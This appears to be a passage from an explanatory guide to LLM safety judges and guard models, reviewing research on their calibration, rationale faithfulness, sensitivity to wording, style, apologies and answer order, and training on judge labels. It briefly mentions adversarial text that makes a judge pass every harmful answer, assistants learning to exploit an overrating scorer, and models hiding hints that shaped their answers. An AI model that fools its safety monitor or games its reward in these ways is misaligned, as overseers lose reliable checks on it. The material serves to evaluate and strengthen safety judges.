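A hesitant mistake and a confident one lower accuracy equally. The difference matters to a developer who wants to block only the messages that are almost certainly unsafe, or to keep only the most reliable labels. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, therefore also measured how many unsafe items a model still caught after the cut-off for "unsafe" was raised until the model wrongly flagged at most 1% of safe items.

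The cut-off needs a score for each item, and the researchers used the rescaled probability of "unsafe", as in a soft label. Without reasoning, they read it directly after the prompt. With reasoning, they let the model finish its chain of thought first. The table shows averages over nine sets of prompts and answers:

| Model | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy, direct | Recall at 1% false positives, reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, direct |
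|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned for safety | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3-1B | 65.8% | 54.5% | 3.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.7% | 80.0% | 29.5% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 78.6% | 21.7% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.9% | 79.4% | 30.4% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8% | 80.5% | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.6% | 80.4% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| K2-Think | 82.4% | 81.7% | 16.1% | 39.8% |
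| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 80.2% | 81.9% | 22.3% | 39.9% |

Seven of the nine models were more accurate with reasoning, but only the smallest model and the fine-tuned one gained more than three points. The last three models in the table, which are built to reason, either gained almost no accuracy or lost some. Recall at the strict cut-off fell for all nine.

The effect of reasoning on the fine-tuned model also varied widely between test sets, which the averages don't show. On OpenAI's moderation set, reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 66.6% to 81.4%. On XSTest, which checks for exaggerated caution, reasoning lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 84.8%, and recall at the strict cut-off fell from 78.2% to zero.

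To find the cause, Chegini and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after every token and checked what verdict the model would have given. For one harmless message, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start to 99% by the end. Averaged over all the safe items that a model wrongly flagged, the probability climbed steadily in each model they examined this way. This is probably because the model writes each step to fit the steps before it. By the end, the probability mostly reflects how well the verdict fits the argument, so it can be high even when the argument is bad.

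After reasoning, the fine-tuned model gave most items a score below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many that it got wrong. Without reasoning, it gave more scores between 0.3 and 0.7, and its mistakes tended to be among these less certain scores. With reasoning, a cut-off high enough to exclude nearly all the confident mistakes also excludes most of the truly unsafe items. Constitutional AI reported the same problem in 2022 and clamped the probabilities of a judge that reasoned.

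### What this means for filtering labels

Suppose a developer uses the fine-tuned model to label the 10,000 conversations from the worked example, 1,000 of which are unsafe. With reasoning and the normal cut-off of 0.5, the model has a recall of 76.9% and a false positive rate of 15.3%. It would correctly flag 769 conversations and wrongly flag 1,377, so 64% of its "unsafe" labels would be wrong.

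The developer might then keep only the most confident "unsafe" labels, by raising the cut-off until 90 safe conversations remain flagged, which is 1% of them:

| Score used for the filter | Correct "unsafe" labels kept | Wrong "unsafe" labels kept | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reasoning | 138 | 90 | 39% |
| Direct | 400 | 90 | 18% |

Filtering by the score after reasoning would discard most of the unsafe examples, and two in five of the remaining "unsafe" labels would still be wrong. The direct score keeps almost three times as many correct "unsafe" labels for the same number of mistakes. This assumes that the average rates from the nine test sets hold for the developer's data. A stronger judge would make fewer errors with or without reasoning, but the comparison shows why a score of 99% after a long chain of thought overstates how reliable an "unsafe" label is.

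### Ways to recover the doubt

The simplest fix is to run the judge in both modes and average the two scores. Chegini and colleagues tried this with the five ordinary models in the table. Qwen2.5-7B reached 79.2% accuracy and 34.3% recall at the strict cut-off, both slightly better than in either mode alone. For Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy rose to 82.2%, the best of the three methods, while recall was 33.0%, closer to the direct score's 36.1% than to the 24.1% after reasoning. With Llama-3-8B, averaging matched the direct score on recall but was one point less accurate. Averaging therefore recovers most of the recall that reasoning loses, and getting the direct score as well adds little computation because the judge writes almost nothing to produce it.

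The two scores are also useful separately for labelling. If an item scores 0.40 directly and 0.98 after reasoning, the chain of thought changed the outcome, and a person could check whether the change was justified. Chegini and colleagues tested the average of the two scores for screening content, so it is still an inference that the scores would help in choosing which labels to review.

Another option is to sample several chains of thought, as in the earlier vote on the tablet question. Each chain may look certain, but a split of six to two shows that the judge could give either label. Chegini and colleagues cite Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning alone does not reliably show a model's uncertainty and that sampling is necessary.

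Sampling several chains of reasoning can make the labels worse. When Lee and colleagues averaged the verdicts of 16 chains on the summary task, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%. They did not report this test for harmlessness. Agreement was lower when they allowed more randomness in the choice of words, but using 4 chains or 16 made almost no difference. The drop therefore probably came from the randomness, which may produce poorer rationales, and not from the averaging. A developer could take the label from a single run without randomness and use the sampled chains only to measure uncertainty.

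Asking the judge to state its confidence works badly. Chegini and colleagues had QwQ-32B give its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. With reasoning, recall at the strict cut-off was 15.5%, compared with 16.8% using token probabilities under the same prompt. Without reasoning, it was 10.0%, compared with 30.6%. On several test sets, stated confidence gave zero recall. Models tend to use only a few round numbers, so if more than 1% of the safe items get the highest number, no cut-off can separate those items from the unsafe ones.

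Instructing the models to answer "unsafe" only when at least 90% certain helped more. On ToxicChat, it raised recall after reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Direct scoring still did better overall.

### Whether the rationale explains the verdict

Whether a rationale records how the judge reached its decision depends partly on when the judge wrote it. If a developer supplies the label and asks the judge to explain it, the explanation cannot have caused the label. Sreedhar and colleagues produced their training rationales this way, and had to filter out those in which the model openly mentioned the label it had been given.

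Reasoning first clearly affects a judge's verdicts. In Chegini and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items when it did not reason first. With reasoning, it correctly labelled 705 of these as safe, but it wrongly flagged 63 safe items that it had previously labelled correctly. Its overall accuracy still fell, so it must have missed more unsafe items. A developer who read only the corrected false alarms would therefore overestimate how much the reasoning helped.

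But reasoning that affects a verdict may still leave out part of what decided it. Researchers call a rationale faithful if it reflects the real grounds for the decision. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which researchers slipped a hint into a question. The models often followed the hint but did not mention it in their rationales. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that reasoning models' rationales also seldom mentioned the use of hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

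Tapwal and colleagues then tested judges directly by having five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compare pairs of summaries, which in most experiments were paraphrases of each other. The researchers labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by an older program, swapped the labels, or replaced them with an uninformative badge. Since the texts stayed the same, any change in the verdict or the explanation had to come from the labels.

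The explanations changed considerably even when the verdict stayed the same. Mistral's explanation leaned towards the description that matched the label in about 43% of these cases, Llama's in 25% to 35%, and those of the other three judges in at most about 10%. A reader who saw only the explanation would think the judge had found these qualities in the text.

The judges also changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts when they first saw the labels swapped and then saw the correct labels. Asking them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency did not help. It made them easier to mislead in another test, where the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. The padding shifted 9 to 14 percentage points of the verdicts towards the longer summary when the judges had these criteria, and 4 to 11 points when they did not. A list of criteria apparently gives a judge more opportunities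 to credit superficial qualities.

This may be partly because the judge decided before it wrote its reasons. The prompts that Tapwal and colleagues print for both methods put the verdict before the explanation. In their own method, the judge first writes notes on each criterion and quotes supporting passages. It cannot edit these notes afterwards and must derive its scores and verdict from them alone. With this method, only 5% to 22% of verdicts changed after the correct labels appeared, and padding made a difference of at most 2 points.

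Some of that stability comes from calling ties. The judges that worked from fixed notes called 82% to 94% of the equivalent pairs a tie, while those that gave a direct verdict almost never did. A safety judge that must answer "safe" or "unsafe" has no comparable option unless the policy includes a third label, such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial". The study also reports no margins of error, and its judges are small by current standards. Its method would still be easy to adapt: a safety judge could quote the relevant words of the message and the policy before giving a verdict.

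*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a hint does not always make a rationale unfaithful. A rationale is a summary, so it can describe the real reasoning without listing every influence. Nor does mentioning a hint show that it influenced the answer, since a model may repeat a hint only to reject it. This makes the older results weaker evidence of deception, but a reviewer still can't tell from the rationale whether an unmentioned cue decided the label.

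### Checking labels by reading the rationales

*C2-Faith* (2026) uses a different definition of faithfulness, which requires the reasoning to support the answer and not merely sound plausible. A reviewer can check this more easily because it requires only the text. If a rationale calls the tablet question unsafe because the user "admits wanting to hurt someone", the reviewer can see that the message contains no such admission. But a rationale can pass this check and still support a wrong label if the judge has left out a relevant fact or an exception in the policy.

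Other models may be poor at such reviews. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), a small Qwen3 model judged whether another model's answers were correct. On one set of questions, about 36% of the answers were correct. The judge accepted 63.8% of all the answers when it saw them alone, and 93.6% when it also saw the reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 54.6% to 41.2%. A developer who shows a second model the first judge's rationale and asks whether the label is right may therefore find that the second model approves nearly every label.

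Automated searches for particular faults in rationales also need checking. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* used gpt-oss-20b to find rationales that mentioned relying on a hint. The model was 80% accurate against human annotations, but its precision was only 36%, so nearly two-thirds of the rationales it flagged did not mention relying on one. GPT-4o's precision on the same items was 80%.

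A model's explanations may sway people too. Liu and colleagues asked three annotators to relabel items where their GuardReasoner model disagreed with the original human labels, and showed them the model's verdict and explanation. With the corrected labels, the largest GuardReasoner model's F1 on prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9, a gain of 8.8 points, compared with 3.3 for GPT-4o with reasoning and 0.9 for Llama Guard 3.

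The other models' gains suggest that some of the original labels were wrong and that the explanations helped the annotators find them. But the annotators reviewed only labels that disagreed with GuardReasoner's answers, and they read only GuardReasoner's explanations. They agreed with each other at a high rate, 93.8%, but this may be partly because all three had read the same explanation. The experiment can't show how many labels they would have changed without it.

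It is safer for reviewers to label the item from the message and the policy first, and to read the rationale only if their label differs from the judge's. They can then check the rationale for facts they overlooked, having already reached their own conclusion. For doubtful items, the developer could also have the judge write the best case for each label. If the case for "safe" on the tablet question is as convincing as the case for "unsafe", the judge's original rationale was weak evidence that its label was right, however persuasive it seemed.

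## What changes a verdict when it should not

A judge should give a harmful answer the same label whether the answer is a list or a story, and whether the policy has one rule or fifty. In experiments, judges often don't. They become more lenient when the policy has more rules, and rewording their instructions can more than double the share of answers they flag. Many older judges also rate a harmful answer as safer if it begins with an apology.

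### Testing a judge without gold labels

These experiments change a detail of an item that has no bearing on safety, then compare the judge's verdicts on the two versions. If a developer replaces "gran" with "grandmother" in the tablet question, the right label stays the same, whatever it is. If the judge's verdict changes, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. The developer doesn't need to know which one, so the test requires no gold labels and can cover as many items as the developer has the resources to run. As with disagreement between two judges, the share of changed verdicts gives only a lower limit on the error rate, because the test misses every item that the judge gets wrong both times.

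The test works only if the change is irrelevant. Turning the tablet question into a scene from a novel might alter what the writer wants, so people should check a sample of the altered items. Some verdicts also change by chance. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, ran 11 judges repeatedly on the same input with randomness in word choice switched off. Most barely varied, but Llama 3 70B, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o changed 3.1% to 5.7% of their verdicts. Researchers need to find more changes than that before they can attribute them to the alteration.

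### One rule or fifty-seven

A safety policy usually contains many rules, and an item that breaks any one of them breaks the policy. If v₁ to v_k are the verdicts on k rules, with 1 for a violation and 0 for none, then

verdict on the whole policy = max(v₁, v₂, …, v_k)

A judge that finds a violation of one rule should also find a violation when it checks a longer list containing that rule. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (November 2026), Liao, Nadeem and colleagues at Princeton showed that judges can fail to do this. They call the failure multi-rule inconsistency.

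In one case, a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. The chatbot replies that it is generally safe, suggests trying it for a few weeks and does not advise the user to ask a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 first judged this reply against a single rule, which allows information but not regulated advice, and found a violation. The researchers then gave it 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave. The list included the same rule, but the judge found no violations. In its reasoning, it mentioned only "a minor concern about missing a safety disclaimer".

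Three other judges made similar mistakes. Olmo-3-32B assessed a reply telling a user that the user's family would be better off if the user died. It found a violation when given only the rule against encouraging self-harm, but when given all 57 rules, it reasoned that the reply was cautious. GPT-OSS-120B, given the full list, treated a reply urging a slightly drunk user to take the wheel from a drunker friend as encouraging safe behaviour. Gemma-4-31B excused a reply that suggested physical tests to a user in a mental health crisis.

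Every model the researchers tested became less consistent as the list grew, and the change was almost always towards leniency. A developer who puts a whole policy into one prompt may therefore get a training set with too many unsafe items labelled "safe".

A longer list of rules can change the right answer, because one rule may contain an exception to another. That does not seem to explain the melatonin case, where the judge saw nothing serious enough to report. But when verdicts are inconsistent, the stricter one is not necessarily correct. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, which tested judges on 5,000 real conversations using rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, found that models generally read rules broadly. Some judges may therefore apply a rule too strictly when it is the only one they are given, and come closer to its intended meaning when they see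 it among many others.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had judges check answers in medicine and science against a list of criteria, either one at a time or all at once. Checking them all at once lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also led a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, to mark criteria as met more often, especially those in the early and middle parts of the list. GPT-OSS-20B's verdicts changed much less, so a stronger judge may reduce the problem. The accuracy figures are less certain than the changes in verdicts because the gold labels came from a vote of three larger models.

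Checking every rule separately avoids the inconsistency but has its own costs. With 57 rules, the judge has to run 57 times per item, and false alarms accumulate. If each check wrongly flags 1% of safe items and these errors are independent, the chance that at least one check flags a safe item is

1 − 0.99⁵⁷ = 44%

Liao and colleagues also tried to make judges consistent on the full list. Training the judge further and rewriting the rules more clearly both helped, but prompting the judge to reason in a structured way did not reliably help. The benefit of clearer rules is consistent with *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, which found that for 20 of 56 rules, five models disagreed in more than half of the conversations. When a rule can be read in several ways, the other rules on the list probably have more influence on the verdict.

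### How the instructions are worded

Changing a judge's instructions can change its verdicts even when the rules stay the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. The prompts varied in whether they told the judge to assess each claim in an answer separately and whether they cast it as an experienced safety evaluator, with three wordings for each of the four combinations. The judge labelled the answers that six chatbots gave to 400 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests.

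The judge labelled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, depending on the prompt. Most of this difference came from surface wording, since prompts with the same structure and the same role for the judge still produced rates up to 20.1 percentage points apart. Agreement between two prompts, measured by kappa, averaged 0.62.

Across the wordings, the share of answers labelled harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points for copyright and by at most 5.4 points for any other category, including weapons and cybercrime. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the test, so they alone could move the overall rate by about ten points. The rate for harassment did not change, but only because the judge found no harmful answers there under any wording.

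Without human labels, Zhang could not establish which prompt was most accurate. Still, the result means that the phrasing of the prompt can determine how strictly a whole training set is labelled. Developers could label a few hundred items with several phrasings to see which categories are affected, then have people decide the disputed cases.

The format of the verdict matters too. Möller and Ostermann (2026) report that the same model gives systematically different scores when it has to rate from 1 to 5 instead of answering "true" or "false".

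### Style and stock phrases

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, left the instructions alone and changed the style of the answers. They took 100 chatbot answers, half of them unsafe, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. Human annotators labelled the new versions without seeing the old labels and agreed with them at least 99% of the time. The researchers then ran four safety classifiers on every version. The stories caused the most trouble:

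| Judge | Unsafe answers missed, original | Unsafe answers missed, as stories | Safe answers flagged, original | Safe answers flagged, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

With the story form, three of the four judges missed more unsafe answers and flagged fewer safe ones, so it apparently made them more likely to rate any answer as safe. Llama Guard 3 moved slightly the other way. Its false alarms rose by six points, but each percentage is based on 50 answers, so that is only three answers. By comparison, the HarmBench classifier missed 12 more unsafe answers. Bulleted lists made almost no difference, and the news style mainly affected the HarmBench classifier, which missed 24% of unsafe answers.

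The size of the error matters for training because Menon and colleagues' guarantee holds only when the error rate is below 50%. On unsafe stories, the HarmBench classifier stays below that limit, but ShieldGemma exceeds it by missing 70% of them.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested stock phrases that often appear in safe answers. They put an apology and a refusal in front of an answer and left the rest unchanged, including any harmful content. The judge then had to pick the safer of the two versions or call a tie, and a tie was always the correct verdict.

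In a second test, the judges compared answers from two different chatbots, and the researchers measured how much an apology changed one chatbot's share of wins. They also measured the effect of swapping the order of the answers. The table gives results for seven of the 11 judges, in percentage points. A positive number in the first two columns means the judge favoured the apology, and a positive number in the last column means the judge favoured whichever answer came first.

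| Judge | Apology, otherwise identical answers | Apology, answers from two chatbots | Order, answers from two chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +18 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | −12 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | +13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |

GPT-4 Turbo almost always preferred the version with the apology. Arguably, a harmful answer with an apology is marginally better than one without, and a judge looking for any difference between two nearly identical texts will find that one. The effect was much smaller in the second test, which is closer to real labelling. It was still large enough to matter for a developer who trains an assistant on such comparisons, because some of the preferred answers would combine an apology with harmful content.

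Other additions mattered less. About half of the judges marked an answer down for citing a made-up source. Lengthening an answer without changing its meaning moved the win rates by at most about two points. Larger models were not consistently more robust, and the judges that agreed best with people did not necessarily resist these phrases. A developer who chose a judge only by its agreement with human labels could therefore pick one that is easily swayed.

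These judges date from 2024 or earlier, but newer models also respond to style. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on general questions. All five had a style bias, with scores between 0.10 and 0.76, and mostly favoured answers with formatting such as headings and bullet points over plain prose. Llama and two Gemini models also favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter ones.

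People can also write text specifically to mislead a judge. Eiras and colleagues found that some of this text made a judge pass every harmful answer in their test.

### Which answer comes first

When a judge compares two answers, their order can decide the result. Claude 3 Haiku favoured the second answer so strongly that swapping the order moved a chatbot's win rate by 29 points. Llama 3 70B favoured the first answer by 18 points. The effect was usually weaker when the two answers were nearly identical, probably because many judges recognised them as equal. Soumik found almost no order effect in the newer judges, with order-effect scores of at most 0.04, but that test did not focus on safety.

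The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and average the results, as Lee and colleagues did. For answers A and B,

label = ½ × [P(B preferred when B is first) + P(B preferred when B is second)]

Suppose B is the careful answer to the tablet question. The judge prefers it with probability 0.90 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second, for an average of 0.75. If coming first adds 0.15 to an answer's probability and coming second subtracts 0.15, averaging removes the order effect exactly. If the judge only names a winner, without a probability, and picks whichever answer comes first both times, the two votes cancel and the developer can treat the pair as a tie or drop it.

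Averaging the verdicts from both orders doubles the cost of labelling and corrects only for the effect of order. A judge that favours apologies will still favour the answer that apologises, whichever order the two answers appear in.

### Repairs that researchers have tested

One fix is to train the judge on many different sets of criteria, or rubrics, so that it learns to apply whichever one the prompt contains. Lim, Choi and Kim (2026) did this with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model in *Reliable to Expressive*. They used about 28,000 examples with fixed rubrics written by humans. For about 27,000 more, GPT-4.1 wrote a separate rubric to fit each example and its human label. The researchers discarded rubrics that led a judge to a label other than the human one.

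Training used only fixed rubrics in the first two of ten passes through the data. The share of new, individual rubrics then rose by ten percentage points per pass, to 80% in the last one. The test used 520 labelled answers about financial topics and three rubrics that defined harm in different ways but had the same gold labels. The judges gave their verdicts without writing out any reasoning.

| Judge | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Range, in points |
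|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 59.6% | 84.2% | 24.61 |
| Gemma 3 before this training | 85.2% | 91.4% | 6.16 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 92.2% | 94.6% | 2.39 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91.0% | 92.3% | 1.35 |
| Gemma 3, fixed rubrics only | 91.7% | 93.2% | 1.44 |
| Gemma 3, both kinds mixed from the start | 89.2% | 92.8% | 3.60 |
| Gemma 3, individual rubrics added gradually | 94.1% | 94.9% | 0.76 |

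Most of the improvement came from ordinary training with fixed rubrics, which reduced the range from 6.16 to 1.44 points. Gradual training reduced it further, but 0.68 points is only three or four of the 520 answers. The accuracy gain of one to two and a half points is more useful. Mixing in the new rubrics from the start made the judge less stable, so varied training data can do harm if it is introduced too early.

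Another repair is to give the judge a rubric written for each prompt. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, a Tencent study published in October, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the rubrics from a detailed description of each type of harm. Each rubric lists four or five specific harms that an answer might cause, with exemptions for each. For the tablet question, one entry might be naming a dangerous number of tablets, with an exemption for telling the user how to reach a poison helpline.

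The researchers compared three kinds of instructions on 236 answers that people had labelled:

| Instructions to the judge | Agreement with people | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| General safety prompt | 87.29% | 30 |
| Detailed description of the type of harm | 86.86% | 31 |
| Rubric for the individual prompt | 95.34% | 11 |

A longer general policy did not help, but specific criteria removed nearly two-thirds of the disagreements. The advantage also held with two other judge models. Judges using the same rubrics agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.864, and experts approved 251 of the 252 rubrics they reviewed.

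A flawed rubric can also cause every judge that uses it to make the same error. If the rubric for the tablet question omits the risk to the grandmother, all the judges may overlook that risk, and their agreement will make the verdict look more reliable than it is. The model that writes the rubrics also makes many of the decisions that the judge would otherwise make. Writing a rubric for each item adds a step to every label, unless many answers share a prompt and can use the same rubric.

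Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that a carefully chosen panel of several models agreed more closely with people than single judges did and was less swayed by stock phrases, but these phrases still affected even the best panels. Most of the models favoured apologies, so a vote among them keeps much of that preference.

Running a judge several times can filter out verdicts that change by chance. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, began to flag a message only if every run of the judge found a fault. The team also relaxed the criteria and chose a suitable model for each of its 21 checks. Together these changes cut confirmed false alarms by 99% and raised precision from 0.6% to 49%. The checks still caught every case in an artificial set of extreme failures, but that set does not show what happened to borderline cases. Under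 MagicSchool's rule, the tablet question would no longer raise a flag, because only six of eight runs labelled it unsafe.

### A steady judge can still be wrong

A judge that labelled every item "safe" would pass all of these consistency tests. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, the right labels were the same under all three rubrics, so a judge that ignored the rubric would also have scored a perfect range of zero. Stability across rubrics therefore doesn't show whether a judge understands the rubrics or ignores them.

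*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities by changing the policy so that some labels had to change. The 13 judges it tested were generally steady when the prompt included irrelevant information. They were also about as accurate with no policy as with the standard one, which suggests that they were already applying similar rules from their training.

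The researchers then wrote two unusual policies. One allowed any mention of self-harm and banned any mention of sexual content. The other banned even neutral information on sensitive subjects, such as where to find resources on self-harm. On a set of prompts in four languages, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but the judges changed only about 5%.

The judges adapted to the new rules more than twice as well, though still not fully, when the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety. They apparently understood much of the policy but kept to their learned idea of what is unsafe. A developer whose policy departs from that idea could therefore get the same wrong label for every item on which the two differ, however the prompt is worded.

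Developers can look for this kind of error by making changes that should alter the verdict. If the user in the tablet question asks how to lock the tablets away instead of how many would be dangerous, an "unsafe" label should become "safe". If it does not, at least one of the two labels is wrong. But a judge can pass this test too and still misjudge the original question, and developers would need a gold label to detect that error.

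## What happens to models trained on the labels

In the best-known comparisons, from 2022 and 2023, assistants trained on a judge's labels did at least as well as those trained on human labels. Guard models that learn a rationale with each label usually score a few points higher than those that learn only the label, mainly on material unlike their training data. The risk is greater when a judge or its stand-in scores an assistant's answers during training, because the assistant can learn to write whatever the scorer overrates.

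### A judge's labels against human labels

Lee and colleagues used the largest PaLM 2 model as the judge and trained assistants based on the smallest one. They started from a public set of answer pairs in which people had picked the safer answer. They trained one assistant on those human choices and another on the judge's choices for the same pairs. In both cases, a reward model learned to predict the choices, then scored the assistant's answers during reinforcement learning. Human raters marked as harmless 88% of answers from the assistant trained on the judge's choices, 76% from the one trained on human choices, and 64% from one trained without reinforcement learning.

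The judge succeeded even though it had agreed with the human choices on at most about 72% of the harmlessness pairs, probably in part because some of its errors were random and averaged out, as judge A's did in the earlier example. The human choices also contain mistakes, and the people who made them may have judged harm differently from the people who rated the final answers.

The harmless rate also doesn't measure whether an answer is useful. As Bai and colleagues point out, an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless. Lee and colleagues tested helpfulness in a separate experiment, where raters preferred the judge-trained assistant to the baseline 63% of the time and preferred the human-trained one to the baseline 64% of the time. That experiment can't show how many harmless requests the safer assistant refused. OpenAI's test of Rule-Based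 Rewards measured both harmlessness and usefulness, and the assistant trained with a model as grader answered far more harmless requests than the one trained on human ratings.

In Constitutional AI, crowdworkers compared assistants in open-ended conversations and found that, at a given level of helpfulness, those trained on the judge's harmlessness labels were less harmful than those trained on human labels. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human labels. These came from earlier crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so the assistants trained on them became evasive. For the new comparison, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. This instruction matched the training goal of the judge-trained assistants more closely.

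The judge may not need to be larger than the student. Lee and colleagues trained a student to write summaries using a judge of the same size, the smallest PaLM 2 model. People preferred the student's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the largest model was the judge. They did not report this test for harmlessness. They also found that combining human and model feedback worked no better than human feedback alone.

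### GuardReasoner's recipe

Most experiments with rationales start from existing labels, so they test what the reasons add to a label, not a judge's own verdicts. For *GuardReasoner*, Liu and colleagues took four public datasets with safety labels and had GPT-4o write step-by-step reasoning for each label. This produced 127,544 examples with about 3.6 steps each. They then trained student models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write the reasoning and three verdicts: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer refuses the request.

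A second stage of training concentrates on hard items. The student labels each training item several times, with random sampling so that its outputs vary. An item counts as hard if some outputs match the existing label and others don't. DPO then trains the student to prefer a matching output, including its reasoning, to one that doesn't match. Items with more mismatches get more weight, within a range of 0.8 to 1.2. To find more hard items, the researchers also used three students trained on different parts of the data. The largest student learned from about 15,000 of these pairs of outputs.

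The second stage treats every existing label as correct. If a label is wrong but the student has learned the right pattern from similar items, many of the student's outputs will disagree with the label, and the item will get extra weight. The second stage may therefore teach some wrong labels more thoroughly than the first.

Liu and colleagues also trained students without reasoning. The table shows F1, out of 100, averaged over the three tasks:

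| Training | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, largest dataset | 74.3 | 73.6 | 78.9 |
| Labels only, all four datasets | 74.7 | 72.7 | 67.5 |
| Labels and reasoning, all four datasets | 81.0 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| The same, then training on hard items | 82.0 | 82.6 | 84.0 |

With all four datasets, reasoning raised the largest student's score by almost 16 points over label-only training. Much of that gain is because the label-only version did poorly on refusals, where its F1 fell from 87.7 with one dataset to 56.6 with four, perhaps because the datasets covered refusals differently. Label-only training on four datasets worked well for harmful answers, and there reasoning raised F1 only from 79.8 to 80.0. Compared with the better label-only version of the largest student, the average gain was about 4.5 points.

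Training on hard items added only 0.7 to 1.0 points. Rad, Nghiem and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Input Guardrails*, also found, with just 400 training examples, that supervised training on reasoning gave most of the improvement in all four models they tested, and that two kinds of preference training added little. Their best model reached an F1 of 96.1, but the safe prompts in the test were everyday questions, which are easy to tell from attacks. Part of that model's improvement came from formatting, since the share of its verdicts in an invalid format fell from 16.8% before training to 0.3% after.

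### Whether the student surpassed its teacher

Liu and colleagues report that their largest student scored an average of 5.74 points higher than GPT-4o with reasoning, the model that wrote the student's training rationales. But the averages in their results, 84.09 and 78.62, differ by 5.47 points. The student led on 12 of the 13 tests, and GPT-4o led by 4.8 points on the other, OpenAI's moderation set.

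The student model outscored GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had supplied only the reasoning in the student's training data. The verdicts came from the datasets, and GPT-4o was tested without those labels. WildGuard, an older guard model that writes no reasoning, averaged 82.0 in the same comparison, so a small model trained on this kind of data could beat GPT-4o without any rationales. GPT-4o's score was probably also lower because its refusals to classify items counted as "harmful" verdicts.

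The student's lead does not seem to come from familiarity with the test material. Six of the 13 tests come from the same collections as the training data. The student led by an average of 5.2 points on those six and 6.8 on the other seven, although one test of harmful answers, where it led by 19.5 points, accounts for much of the 6.8.

The source of the labels matters more. Liu and colleagues describe them as human-annotated, but about 68% of the examples come from WildGuard's training set, part of a collection that Sreedhar and colleagues describe as labelled by both people and language models. If many of those labels came from models, GuardReasoner was partly trained on model verdicts, with GPT-4o's explanations added. Its lead over GPT-4o would then not show what human labels plus model reasoning can achieve.

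If models supplied a large share of the labels, one result would also be more relevant to judge-made training data. People labelled WildGuard's test set, according to Sai and colleagues, and the student beat GPT-4o on it by 5.6 to 6.8 points in all three tasks. In that case, training partly on model verdicts would have produced a student that matched human labels better than GPT-4o did. To settle the question, researchers would need to train the same student twice with the same rationales, once on human labels and once on model labels.

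### What the rationale adds

Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *THINKGUARD*, put the rationale after the verdict. GPT-4o and a second large model wrote critiques to fit the human labels in the BeaverTails dataset. The student, based on Llama Guard 3, learned to give its verdict first and then the critique. Anyone who needs only the label can stop the output there, so the student is as fast as an ordinary guard model. Wen and colleagues compared it with a version trained on the labels alone, using F1 out of 100:

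| Test set | Labels only | Labels and critiques |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, the source of the training data | 83.7 | 82.3 |
| ToxicChat | 56.0 | 63.5 |
| OpenAI moderation set | 75.6 | 75.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 73.8 | 78.7 |

The critiques lowered F1 slightly on held-out items from the training collection and raised it by 7.5 and 4.9 points on two of the three other sets. A developer who tested only on the held-out items would have concluded that the critiques didn't help.

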